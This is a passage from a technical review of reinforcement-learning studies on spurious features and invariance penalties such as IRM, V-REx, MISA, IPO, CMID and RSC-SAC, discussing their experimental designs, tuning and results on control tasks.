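Zhang and colleagues compared MISA with pooled Soft Actor-Critic and with IRM applied to the critic's loss. Over ten random seeds, MISA had a much smaller generalisation gap than either. They plotted the gap but gave no table of returns at η = 3, so lower training returns could explain part of the reduction.

The comparison also changes several things at once. MISA learns to predict observations and rewards, which can improve a representation even if nothing in it is invariant, and its L1 penalty might also help. Running MISA with α_C = 0 would keep these prediction tasks but remove the classifier's influence on the representation. If that version generalised equally well, the improvement would come from the additional prediction tasks, the separate encoders or the L1 penalty.

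IRM's poor result may be due more to tuning than to its principle. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that IRM was very brittle to tune. In the published version, they report that they searched for a good IRM penalty weight on the cart and pole, and that IRM did better than MISA in their imitation learning test on images after significant tuning. They suggest that IRM benefited there from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the data change as the policy improves, so the gradient penalty has to be satisfied on data that keep changing. Running all the methods on a fixed set of recorded cart and pole data would test this suggestion.

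### V-REx on two further tasks

Krueger and colleagues kept the scale factors and the noise but moved the main test to two other Control Suite tasks: walker_walk, in which a two-legged figure must walk forwards, and finger_spin, in which a jointed finger must keep a hinged object spinning. They copied one or two state variables and again added noise only to the originals. The walker's standard observation has 24 numbers, so noise in one or two may hide even less of the state than in the cart and pole task.

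| | Zhang and colleagues | Krueger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main test | cartpole_swingup | walker_walk, finger_spin |
| Variables copied | One | One or two |
| Environment label as input | Yes | None described |
| Additional predictions | Next observation and reward, in MISA | Next three rewards |
| Methods compared with pooled training | MISA, IRM | V-REx, IRM |
| Loss that the IRM penalty acts on | Critic's loss | Not stated |
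| Measure | Generalisation gap | Performance at η = 3 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 10 per task |

Their agent learned one representation for both training environments from the errors of the critic and the additional reward predictor. The predictor took the next three actions as input, which matters because future rewards depend on the agent's actions as well as its current state.

V-REx outperformed both IRM and pooled training at η = 3 on both tasks. This is better evidence about invariance penalties than the MISA result in two respects. It measures performance in the unseen environment directly, and the reward predictor is part of the common set-up, so it should not favour V-REx.

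However, Krueger and colleagues also presented their results as learning curves with bands of one standard error, which can make differences look more certain than they are. If the bands of two methods with ten runs each just touch, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.17. The paper gives no final returns in numbers, so its written results support a ranking of the methods, but not an estimate of how much return V-REx recovered or how close it came to an agent trained at η = 3.

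Neither comparison includes an agent that never received the copy. That agent would show how well a policy can do with the noisy variables alone, which is the performance an invariant policy should reach. With so little noise, it might do nearly as well as an agent with clean sensors. If V-REx did much worse than this agent, either the policy would still be relying on the copy or the penalty would be harming it in some other way.

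### Which loss the penalty changes

Krueger and colleagues do not specify in the paper whether the penalty in their V-REx experiment equalises the reward predictor's loss, the critic's loss or both, although they released their code. The answer affects how to interpret the penalty weight of 1 that they chose.

With two training environments, the factor by which V-REx rescales each environment's gradient, given earlier for the average loss, becomes

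1 + β(R_e − R̄),

where R̄ is the average of the two losses. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a competent reward predictor has small squared errors. If its losses are 0.02 and 0.01, then at β = 1 the factors are 1.005 and 0.995. The penalty barely changes training, and even at β = 10, the largest weight they tried, the factors are only 1.05 and 0.95.

The critic's errors can be far larger, because the discounted sum of rewards can approach 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the critic's losses are 4 and 2, the factors at β = 1 are 2 and 0, so the environment where the critic does better temporarily has no effect on training. A larger difference between the losses would make one factor negative.

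These losses are invented, and the code may rescale the terms. But the calculation suggests that a penalty of this size on the reward predictor alone would have had very little effect once the predictor was accurate. If the penalty acted on the critic, V-REx did something different from learning invariant reward predictions, because the critic's target is a changing estimate that depends on the current policy. An advantage in return would then be evidence that equalising the errors of a value estimate helps, a case that the theorems on supervised prediction barely cover.

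### Penalty weight and timing

Krueger and colleagues used cartpole_swingup to choose the penalty settings. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and increased the penalty after 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 iterations, which gives 12 combinations for each method. They chose a weight of 1 and an increase after 10,000 iterations, then evaluated once on each of the other two tasks. They therefore didn't tune the settings on the tasks in the main test, but they did tune them on the same kind of shift, because cartpole_swingup also used scaled copies.

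The reported experiments use one setting for both penalties, which may have favoured V-REx. The same weight can affect the two objectives very differently. In the original pole example, a weight of 1 adds about 0.0002 to the V-REx objective at the pooled estimate, but 0.146 to the IRMv1 objective, where the two risks sum to only 0.1. The proportions could be very different in the control tasks. A fair comparison would require tuning the weight and timing separately for each method, with the same number of trials for each.

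The timing follows the advice to increase the penalty after the network has learned predictive features but before it memorises. On Colored MNIST, that point came after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong from the start, the network can satisfy it with a constant prediction before learning anything useful. Krueger and colleagues also tried an exponential schedule, which did significantly worse than a sudden increase.

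On Colored MNIST, training accuracy above 85% shows that a classifier has begun memorising images, because colour predicts 85% of the training labels on average and shape predicts 75%. After a few passes, the network reached 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test. Its accuracy on grey images kept rising afterwards, so it was still learning about shape despite its low test accuracy. The best time to increase the penalty was when accuracy on held-out images, coloured as in training, began to fall behind training accuracy.

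Reinforcement learning has no equally clear sign. The agent keeps adding new steps to its replay buffer, and the critic's loss can rise because the policy has discovered new states. Agents in different tasks are also at different stages of learning after 10,000 iterations. A cart and pole agent may have begun to swing the pole, while a walker may still be falling over. The setting transferred to two new tasks, which is encouraging but does not show how much error in the timing the method can tolerate.

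### Choosing settings without the test environment

Research on image classification shows how much conclusions can depend on the way researchers choose settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which runs competing methods on the same datasets with the same networks and the same hyperparameter search. It compared three rules for choosing settings. *SAND-mask* (2021), which used the benchmark, describes the first rule as holding out a random 20% of the data from each training environment and choosing the settings that do best on that data. The second rule holds out a whole training environment at a time, and the third uses data from the test environment.

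The table gives the accuracy of pooled training under each rule. The average covers all seven datasets in the benchmark's first release.

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| One held-out training environment at a time | 34.2% | 63.8% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 68.9% |

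The rule for choosing settings changes the average by up to 5.1 points for the same method. Colored MNIST, the dataset with a planted spurious feature, accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the first two rules. Choosing settings well therefore matters most for the kind of problem that invariance penalties are meant to solve.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that carefully tuned pooled training did better on average than eight popular alternatives under equal conditions. *SAND-mask* reports almost the same averages for pooled training, 66.6% when settings are chosen using held-out training examples and 68.7% when they are chosen using test data, so the strong baseline does not depend on one set of results. In the DomainBed runs of Krueger and colleagues, V-REx performed about as well as IRM and pooled training when settings were chosen from the training environments.

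Another of their image tests is closer to the procedure in the control experiment. They chose settings on VLCS, a set of four photograph collections, by looking at test results, and then used the same settings on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On VLCS, V-REx averaged 73.3%, IRM 72.5% and pooled training 71.6%. On PACS, most of the advantage over pooled training disappeared. The averages were 71.1%, 70.9% and 70.6% respectively, and the differences between them were about as large as the uncertainty in single PACS scores. In a test on company finances, the methods averaged between 54.6% and 55.5%, with no significant difference.

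These results are consistent with the control experiment. A change from photographs to sketches alters many things at once, and there may be no single unstable feature for a penalty to remove. With scaled copies, the researchers know that one exists. Colored MNIST also has a known unstable feature, but V-REx lost most of its advantage there without test data for tuning. The control result therefore depends on having a development task with the right kind of shift.

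None of DomainBed's three rules would work well for the scaled copies with only two training environments:

- Returns at η = 1 and η = 2 reward an agent for using the copy, so held-out episodes from those environments would tend to favour a weak penalty.
- Training at one scale and testing at the other leaves V-REx with a single environment. The variance of one loss is zero whatever the weight, so this rule cannot choose β at all.
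- Returns at η = 3 would identify the best settings, but the test environment would then no longer be unseen.

The second rule would be usable with three or more training scales, and the equal-risk argument also requires a third scale. A team could train at η = 1 and η = 2, choose the settings at η = 3, and test once at η = 5. Tuning on a related simulated task, as Krueger and colleagues did, is reasonable when researchers know how the sensors will change but not by how much.

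### Does covariate shift explain the advantage?

Krueger and colleagues suggest that V-REx performed best because its robustness to covariate shift outweighed its difficulty with unequal noise. Covariate shift and unequal noise both occur in reinforcement learning, but their experiment did not control either. The two training environments differed only in η.

Unequal noise between the environments may have been only a small problem for V-REx here. The simulator is deterministic, so the true state and the next three actions determine the next three rewards. If a reward predictor ignores the copy, its only source of uncertainty is the sensor noise, which has the same variance at both scales. Its loss can still differ between environments if one contains more states in which a small error matters. The critic's predictions are also uncertain because they depend on the agent's future actions,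 which is another reason it matters where the penalty was applied.

The copy also causes most of the covariate shift, because its range is wider at η = 2 and because a policy that relies on it visits different states at the two scales. An agent that stops using the copy therefore reduces the concept shift, the covariate shift and any resulting difference in noise at the same time, so the curves cannot show which of these changes improved its return.

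At least three other explanations fit the same result. V-REx may have reduced the agent's reliance on the copy more than IRM did. The shared penalty setting may have suited V-REx better. The changing data may also have worsened IRM's performance, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for their own test. The earlier V-REx results on Colored MNIST, where the researchers did deliberately vary covariate shift, make their explanation plausible, but those results come from a classifier trained on fixed images.

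### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the possible causes independently. On the cart and pole, it could have three factors with two settings each:

- Start states: the pole hangs down at the start in every training environment, or it starts upright in one of them.
- Reward noise: the recorded rewards are exact everywhere, or they have random noise with mean zero in one environment. Such noise makes prediction harder there but leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged.
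- The copy: the agent receives a copy with a different η in each environment, or no copy.

This gives eight conditions. Running pooled training, IRM and V-REx with ten seeds each in every condition takes 240 runs, not counting tuning. Each method should have its own penalty settings, and the penalty should be applied to the critic and the reward predictor in separate runs. Training at η = 1, 2 and 3 would satisfy the three-scale requirement, and testing at 0.5, 5 and −1 would cover smaller, larger and reversed copies.

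If V-REx does better than IRM because it is more robust to covariate shift, its advantage should grow when the start states differ and should remain without the copy. If it does better because it ignores the copy, the advantage should disappear when the copy is removed. Reward noise in one environment should reduce the advantage in either case, and the size of the reduction would show whether unequal noise matters at realistic levels. If the advantage vanished after tuning the two methods separately, that would suggest it came from the shared penalty setting. If it vanished on a fixed dataset, that would suggest it came from IRM's difficulty with changing data.

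Returns alone would leave some doubt about what the policy uses. Researchers can measure this directly in a simulator by changing only the copied value in the observation and recording how much the action changes. If the policy ignores the copy, the action does not change. The same test on the environment label would show whether the label contributed to the failures in the experiment with MISA.

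The experiment should also include an agent with memory, since memory could let it infer η and use the copy. The benefit is hard to predict. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* tested agents on dynamics outside their training range. Recurrent memory raised the average score of a simulated four-legged robot from 333 to 704, but a two-legged running robot scored 453 with it and 476 without. Giving the agent a stack of recent observations instead lowered the scores to 263 and 156, respectively. Because the kind of memory matters, a fair test of scaled copies would compare pooled training and V-REx with the same recurrent network.

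## Other experiments with deliberately correlated features

Instead of using a changing scale factor, other researchers have planted unreliable features such as random mixtures of the state, colours correlated with body shapes, and inputs that encode the right action. In most of these experiments, the agent also sees everything it needs without noise, so poor sensors do not explain why it relies on the planted feature.

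### Random copies of the whole state

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that overfit to irrelevant properties of their observations while the task itself stays the same. One example comes from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected the trained policy highlighted the timer, which rises as the character advances. A policy that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. Blacking out the scoreboard during training modestly raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The policies also responded to clouds and textures that move backwards as the character runs forwards.

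To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues kept the dynamics and reward fixed and changed only the observation. Their simplest case is a linear control problem in which the agent observes

o = (W_c s, W_e s)

and takes the action a = Ko, where K is a matrix of weights. The matrix W_c is the same everywhere, while W_e is random and differs between environments. By default, the first part has 100 numbers and the second has 1,000. Each part contains the whole state, so the second is a distractor.

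The best policy over all possible environments gives the distractor zero weight. In a single training environment, however, a policy can take any share of its control signal from the distractor and do equally well. Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent does not remove the distractor's share in a one-step version of the problem.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows why adding a second environment does not solve the problem. Let the state be one number s, and let the ideal action equal s. The distractor is s multiplied by a list w_e of 1,000 random numbers, scaled to length 1. A linear policy with weight k on s and weights v on the distractor takes the action (k + v·w_e)s. It is perfect in both training environments if

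k + v·w₁ = 1 and k + v·w₂ = 1.

These two equations have 1,001 unknown weights, so they have infinitely many solutions. Because random lists of this length are almost at right angles to each other, gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends near k = 2/3, and the distractor supplies the remaining third. In a new environment the distractor contributes almost nothing, so every action is about a third too weak. With ten training environments the shortfall would be about one eleventh.

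This policy makes no error in either training environment, so its IRM and V-REx penalties are both zero. A single scaled copy is easier to rule out, because no nonzero weight on it gives the same result at η = 1 and η = 2. A policy like this is possible here because the distractor has many more numbers than the state. By the same count of equations, a distractor of 1,000 numbers that copies a state of 100 allows such policies with up to ten training environments.

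Song and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the distractor's size. Adding linear layers to the policy, or widening them, reduced the gap. Extra linear layers do not enlarge the set of possible policies, but they change the path gradient descent takes, and here they led to smaller weights. Wider or deeper neural networks had similar benefits in several simulated control tasks, although the effect depended on the task and the type of network.

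They also tested how well image networks could memorise environments when shown only the distractor, converted into an image. No single rule can decode every such image, so a network has to learn each environment separately. In a linear control task, a network with about 600,000 parameters memorised 30 environments but not 50. Another with 622,000 parameters memorised two but not five, and a third with 823,000 could not memorise two. The networks that memorised least also generalised best in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. How well a policy can decode each training environment separately therefore depends on the network's design as well as its size, so a comparison of invariance penalties should use the same network throughout.

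### One policy for each environment

Sonar and colleagues used the linear problem to test Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), which applies the principle of IRM to actions. IPO seeks a representation on which one policy is optimal in every training environment. In practice, the algorithm uses the raw observation as the representation and gives each of the m environments its own policy π_e. The agent always acts with the average,

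π_av = (1/m) Σ_e π_e.

Training goes through the environments in turn, changing only π_e to raise the average policy's return in environment e. It reaches an equilibrium when, for every e, no change to π_e alone would raise that return. If changing any single π_e can make the average equal any possible policy, then the average policy at equilibrium must be optimal in every training environment.

The state in this test had 20 dimensions. One baseline, pooled training, used gradient descent on the combined cost of the training environments. The other, an overparameterised policy, was trained the same way but had two linear layers instead of one. The oracle sees the true state. The table gives the average cost in a new environment over ten seeds, where lower is better.

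| Training environments | Distractor size | Gradient descent | Overparameterised | IPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 65.9 | 50.9 | 56.5 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 115.0 | 105.1 | 93.0 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 32.1 |

IPO had the lowest cost of the three learned policies except with the smallest distractor, where the overparameterised policy did better. With two environments and 1,000 distractor dimensions, IPO's cost was still more than twice the oracle's. Every method improved with more environments. IPO improved most, with its cost falling from 46.7 above the oracle's with two environments to 11.1 above it with ten.

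These results do not show that the invariance requirement caused the improvement. The faulty policy in the small example is optimal in both training environments, so it satisfies IPO's requirement. With a state of 20 numbers and a distractor of 1,000 numbers, similar policies generally exist for up to 50 training environments. Sonar and colleagues used at most ten.

The average of several linear policies is also a linear policy. With plain gradient steps, updating the member policies in turn changes the average exactly as pooled training would if it visited one environment at a time and took smaller steps. Sonar and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step sizes for each member separately, and gave IPO half the learning rate of the baselines. IPO's advantage could come from such details of training. A pooled baseline that visits the environments in turn, with its own tuned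 learning rate, would test this.

In the coloured-key task, training used 48 small grids, half with red keys and half with green. The observation encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the grey keys used at test put the colour input far outside its training range, much as η = 3 does for a scaled copy. A separate input identifies the object as a key, whatever its colour. IPO and pooled training with PPO both averaged a reward of 0.94 in training. With grey keys, IPO averaged 0.85 ± 0.03 and PPO 0.80 ± 0.12 (standard deviations over ten seeds). The averages differ by about 1.3 standard errors, so IPO's smaller variation between seeds is the clearer result.

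The third test by Sonar and colleagues changed the dynamics rather than the meaning of an observation, so it did not involve a spurious feature. A simulated robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1 and was then tested on doors with friction between 1.1 and 1.5. IPO's success rate was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than PPO's at every friction level tested, over five seeds. PPO often learned to push the door with the outside of the robot's hook, which works less well when the hinge is stiff, whereas IPO always learned to hook the handle.

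### Colours that go with body shapes

In the linear problem, the distractor determines the state exactly within each environment. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) introduced a weaker correlation into four DeepMind Control Suite tasks with image observations. Each task had two versions of the body, such as a narrow cart with a long pole and a wide cart with a short one, and each body required a different policy. In training, body A was blue in 95% of episodes and green in the rest, while body B was green in 95% and blue in the rest. At test time, the researchers either reversed these proportions or made both colours equally likely for each body.

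An agent can see the body's shape directly, but it can easily use colour instead. Making the learned features statistically independent, a common remedy, fails here because colour and shape are correlated in the training data, so separate features for them cannot be independent.

Dunion and colleagues' method, CMID, uses conditional mutual information instead. This measures how much one variable reveals about another once a third is known. For each feature zⁿ at time t, CMID minimises

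I(zⁿ_t ; z⁻ⁿ_t | zⁿ_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where z⁻ⁿ stands for all the other features and a for the action. Suppose that one feature records colour and another records shape. The previous value of the colour feature already gives its current value, so shape adds nothing, even though the two are correlated.

To estimate this quantity, the algorithm creates altered samples by keeping one feature and taking the others from a sample whose previous feature value and action were similar. A classifier learns to tell real samples from altered ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The extra computation increased running time by 67% on average.

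Low conditional information does not guarantee that the features are separate. A single feature that mixed colour and shape would also stay constant during an episode, so its previous value would predict its current value just as well. The main evidence for CMID is therefore its results. The table shows returns immediately after the correlation changed, averaged over five seeds, out of a maximum of 1,000. SVEA is a version of Soft Actor-Critic that trains on altered images for robustness, and CMID adds its objective to SVEA.

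| Task | SVEA, reversed | CMID, reversed | SVEA, no correlation | CMID, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 233 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walker | 461 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Finger | 634 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Hopper | 686 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

Dunion and colleagues also compared CMID with three other methods for learning from images, and CMID did better than all of them on every task. One of the three, TED, which encourages independent features, scored 577 on the reversed cart and pole task, well above SVEA.

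CMID also raised returns in training, so some of its advantage at test comes from learning the task better. SVEA did particularly badly on the rare combinations of body and colour, which became the common ones after the reversal. The agent can learn from these rare episodes, within a single training environment, that colour is not a reliable guide to shape. When the researchers raised the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99, which made such episodes rarer, CMID's performance deteriorated but remained well above SVEA's. A scaled copy provides no such exceptions, because it is always exact within each environment.

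### Correlations from a hidden cause

Two variables can be correlated because an unobserved third variable, a confounder, influences both. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity affects the traffic, and the position of the sun affects the brightness. A special event can bring heavy traffic at night, a combination the car has rarely or never seen.

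Their objective is a worst case over the hidden cause:

maximise over π: min V(π, P), over all P with ρ(P, P_c) ≤ σ.

Here V is the expected return of policy π, P_c is the confounder's distribution in training, ρ measures the distance between distributions, and σ sets how large a change the policy must withstand. Standard robust reinforcement learning considers changes in the transition probabilities without regard to what could cause them. A small allowance for change may then exclude the combination that matters, while a large one makes the policy prepare for situations that cannot occur.

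A theorem shows that if σ is greater than 1/2, there are tasks with T steps and rewards between 0 and 1 in which the standard robust policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 below that of the policy trained against changes in the confounder. The theorem does not show that such tasks are common.

The confounder is hidden, so the practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates its effects by altering recorded states:

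1. It picks one state variable i at random, such as brightness.
2. It looks for another recorded state that differs greatly in that variable but little in the others, by maximising (sⁱ − s_kⁱ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sʲ − s_kʲ)² over the candidates k.
3. It copies that state's value of variable i, which can turn a bright scene with heavy traffic into a dark one.
4. A learned model predicts the next state and reward for the altered state. A penalty encourages the model to use few inputs for each prediction.
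5. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns from a mixture of real and altered data.

Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks with deliberate correlations between variables. In four, a relevant variable was correlated with an irrelevant one, such as the number of vehicles with whether it was day or night. In the other four, both variables mattered, as with the positions of a door and its handle. The test environments broke the correlation. Returns were scaled so that ordinary SAC scored 1 in training conditions. Over the eight shifted tasks, SAC averaged 0.40 and RSC-SAC averaged 0.91. In training conditions RSC-SAC averaged 0.98, only slightly below SAC.

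None of the six other methods in the comparison had a higher average than SAC on the shifted tasks. One of them, DBC, learns features that ignore differences irrelevant to reward and dynamics, so it is the most similar of the six to invariant prediction. It averaged only 0.49 even in training conditions, so its low scores after the shift are weak evidence about invariance.

Ding and colleagues also gave SAC an L1 penalty on the first layer of its networks. This improved robustness when the correlated variable was irrelevant, which makes it more plausible that the L1 penalty in MISA contributed to its smaller generalisation gap. It did not improve robustness when both variables mattered. Any method that works by discarding inputs has this limit, because an agent that needs both variables has to learn to handle them in new combinations.

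Altering states has a drawback when the correlation is genuine, because the swap can produce an impossible state. Performance was good when the algorithm altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but fell sharply above 80%. The method also gave little protection against heavy sensor noise. In a lifting task with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and SAC 0.46.

### Noisy originals and scrambled copies

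In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (2024), Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the scaled-copy experiments. They multiplied the last three state variables by a random matrix, appended the result to the observation, and added Gaussian noise to the three originals. The copies are therefore more accurate than the originals, but each environment uses a different matrix. Because each matrix turns three state variables into three numbers, in general no single linear map recovers the state variables from the copies in even two environments. The large distractors in the linear control problem lacked this property.

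The agent learned by imitation. It received expert demonstrations from five environments and practised in others without seeing the true reward. All the methods were based on GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for behaving like the expert.

Jabri and colleagues' method divides each observation x between a state encoder φ and a noise encoder. One loss makes the two parts independent, and another requires them to reconstruct the observation together. A third makes the state part stable. The algorithm changes the noise part slightly, in the direction that most alters the state part once the observation has been decoded and encoded again. If x̃ is the observation after several such changes, the loss is

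E‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖².

The policy and the classifier receive only φ(x), so this loss discourages them from using anything that the noise part can change. However, the encoders may not assign the scrambled copies to the noise part. The method assumes that causal features stay the same in every environment, but it does not use environment labels to identify them.

In two pendulum tasks and a one-legged hopping task, the method achieved higher returns than its competitors, both in training and in five unseen environments. Two of the competitors received environment labels. One of these was trained to make a classifier as uncertain as possible about the environment, as MISA's shared encoder is. The new method also withstood an increase from three to seven scrambled variables better than the others. Jabri and colleagues give these results only as charts. Because the method's training returns were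 also higher, better learning may again explain part of its advantage at test.

### V-REx on learned models

Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied V-REx itself but did not add a deliberately correlated feature. Their offline reinforcement learning method, DIMORL, treats each demonstrator's recorded data as a separate environment. It trains dynamics and reward models with the V-REx objective to keep prediction losses similar across demonstrators, then trains a policy inside those models.

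The demonstrators acted in the same simulated world, so the same state and action had the same consequences for all of them. They differed only in the states they visited and the actions they took. This is covariate shift, under which V-REx should have an advantage over IRM. The experiment can show whether equal losses help with covariate shift in a control task, but not whether V-REx removes a spurious feature.

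Clark and colleagues used three simulated robots and three datasets for each, with five demonstrators per dataset. They tried V-REx penalty weights β of 0, 5, 10 and 20, where β = 0 is pooled training. For every robot and dataset, models trained with V-REx predicted unseen demonstrators' data better than models trained by pooling, both on average and in the worst case.

The evidence about policies is much weaker. The policy with the highest return came from a model with β above zero in six of the nine datasets. But three of the four values of β were positive, so if β made no difference and each value had the same number of trials, a positive value would produce the best policy in 6.75 of the nine datasets on average. The largest value, β = 20, produced the best policy in five datasets, compared with an expected 2.25, which is slight evidence for a strong penalty. The comparison used three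 seeds, and returns sometimes varied widely; the best setting for one two-legged walker averaged 1,594 with a standard deviation of 1,598.

Clark and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on unseen demonstrators did not correlate well with the returns of the policies trained in them. A policy can exploit a few large errors in a model that is accurate on average. On one robot, V-REx with β of 10 or 20 often prevented the critic's estimates from becoming extreme, which suggests it may stabilise training. David Krueger, the first author of the V-REx paper, is also an author of this one, so it is not an independent test of the method.

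### An agent that never sees the spurious inputs

The previous section proposed a baseline agent that never receives the copy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment with such an agent. The researchers added eight inputs to the four state variables of CartPole, a task in which the agent must keep a pole balanced upright. The added inputs encoded the correct action in four training environments and were pure noise at test. Standard PPO received all twelve inputs, while a version named CausalPPO received only the original four.

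| Version of the task | PPO, training | PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The PPO columns show how completely a policy can come to depend on a shortcut, even when the other inputs are enough to solve the task without noise. The researchers removed the shortcut from CausalPPO's inputs by hand, so the CausalPPO columns do not show that an algorithm can discover it. A generalisation gap near zero was certain in advance, because an agent cannot react to changes in an input it does not receive.

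With the heavier pole, CausalPPO has almost no gap, but its training return is 144 lower than PPO's. The four variables should be enough to balance the pole, so CausalPPO had probably not finished learning. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe IRM-style penalties elsewhere in their survey, but the only baseline in this experiment is PPO with all twelve inputs. Adding IRM and V-REx agents with the same twelve inputs would make the experiment a test of invariant prediction, with CausalPPO as the standard to reach.

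### What each method has to be told

The methods require different knowledge in advance, which limits where each of them can be used.

| Study | Required information | Source of variation in training | Comparison with IRM or V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Neither labels nor causal variables | Several random observation maps | None |
| Sonar and colleagues | Environment labels | Two to ten environments | None |
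| Dunion and colleagues | Neither | Rare exceptions within one environment | None |
| Ding and colleagues | Neither | Artificially altered states | None |
| Jabri and colleagues | Neither | Five demonstration environments | None |
| Clark and colleagues | Demonstrator labels | Five demonstrators | V-REx against pooled training |
| da Costa Cunha and colleagues | The causal variables | None needed | None |

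Environment labels are often easy to get, since an engineer usually knows which robot or sensor produced a recording. Knowing the causal variables is a much stronger requirement, and an engineer who knows them can delete the other inputs. Methods that require neither make other assumptions. CMID needs training data in which the correlation sometimes fails. RSC-SAC needs a state already divided into meaningful variables, such as brightness and traffic density, because it could not swap the brightness of two camera images by exchanging single pixels. Ding and colleagues tested it only on states with few dimensions.

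Only Clark and colleagues compare V-REx with pooled training, and none of these studies includes IRM. Their results therefore don't show how IPO, CMID or RSC-SAC rank against the two penalties. IRM and V-REx could run on the data of Dunion and colleagues or Ding and colleagues only if it were divided into environments. Jabri and colleagues' scrambled copies would suit a direct comparison best, because they combine noisy sensors with a feature whose meaning changes and come from several environments that a researcher could label.

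## Tests with visual distractors

Many robustness tests give the agent images instead of lists of state variables. They usually change the scene's appearance by replacing the background, recolouring objects or moving the camera, but keep the physics and reward the same, so a good policy should act as before. Most of these tests reveal little about spurious features, however, because the parts of the image that change never predicted reward in training.

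### Irrelevant variation and spurious correlation

The usual assumption is that a background affects neither the reward nor the physics, even if it moves by itself, like a television show playing behind a robot. *RePo* (2023), a paper on world models (learned simulators in which an agent can plan or practise), states this explicitly, and Zhang and colleagues assume it for block MDPs.

A feature can satisfy this assumption and still be correlated with reward. The scaled copy does not affect reward but predicts it because it copies the state. In most visual tests, the background is constant or random, so it does not predict reward. For example, one setting in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a study of 14 image-based tasks, uses a single video frame as the background throughout each run.

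An irrelevant background can still cause failures when it changes. Suppose that a linear estimate of the pole's angle includes the term 0.2b − 0.1, where b is the brightness of the background. If b is always 0.5 in training, the term is zero and has no effect. At b = 1, every estimate is 0.1 too high. Adding a second training background with a different brightness fixes this, because the term then adds error during training and pooled training removes it. By contrast, pooled training kept the scaled copy because it lowered the average loss.

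Because real images have thousands of pixels, training on a few backgrounds may not be enough for a policy to generalise, as with the large distractors in the linear control problem. In principle, a greater variety of backgrounds is enough to fix this without an invariance penalty.

Moving the camera is a different kind of change because it alters the image of the robot itself. If the camera moves twice as far away, the pole looks about half as long, much as a new η changes the size of a copied variable. The agent can't ignore the pole, so it has to learn to read the pole's position from any distance, which is more like inferring the scale factor η than discarding the copied variable.

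### MISA on images

MISA uses a shared encoder that should keep only what matters in every environment. Zhang and colleagues tested it on images from cheetah_run, a Control Suite task in which a two-legged robot must run forwards. Both tests used ten random seeds.

In the first test, two training environments had randomly chosen background colours, and two evaluation environments had other random colours. The test measured the learned model's prediction error in the evaluation environments. MISA had a lower error when it trained on both training environments than when it trained on one. A single model trained on the pooled data also benefited from seeing two colours, but less than MISA did. IRM's error started much higher and fell very slowly, and Zhang and colleagues found IRM brittle to tune in this test.

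The second test used imitation learning with new camera angles. An expert policy learned the task from the state variables, and the researchers recorded its behaviour from one camera angle in each of two training environments. They then measured how well each method predicted the expert's actions from a third angle. MISA's test error grew during training, but much more slowly than that of the methods trained on one environment or on pooled data. A heavily tuned IRM later did better than MISA on this test.

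Neither test measured return, which can be low even when errors in predicted actions are small, because those errors can accumulate until a robot falls. In the first test, the background colour predicted only which environment the agent was in, so that test concerns irrelevant variation.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain why irrelevant variation matters. Let δ be the largest error of the learned dynamics model in the original environment, and let L limit how sharply the dynamics can change with the representation. The expected error in a new environment is then at most

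δ + 2L W₁,

where W₁ is the distance between the distributions of representations in the two environments. If a new colour moves the representations far from those seen in training, the bound becomes weak. An encoder that ignores colour keeps W₁ at zero, provided that the agent visits the same states equally often.

### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds background videos, random object colours and random camera positions to six Control Suite tasks. Each of these distractions can stay fixed during an episode (static) or change smoothly (dynamic). The videos start at a random frame and play forwards and backwards, so the background does not indicate how much of the episode has passed.

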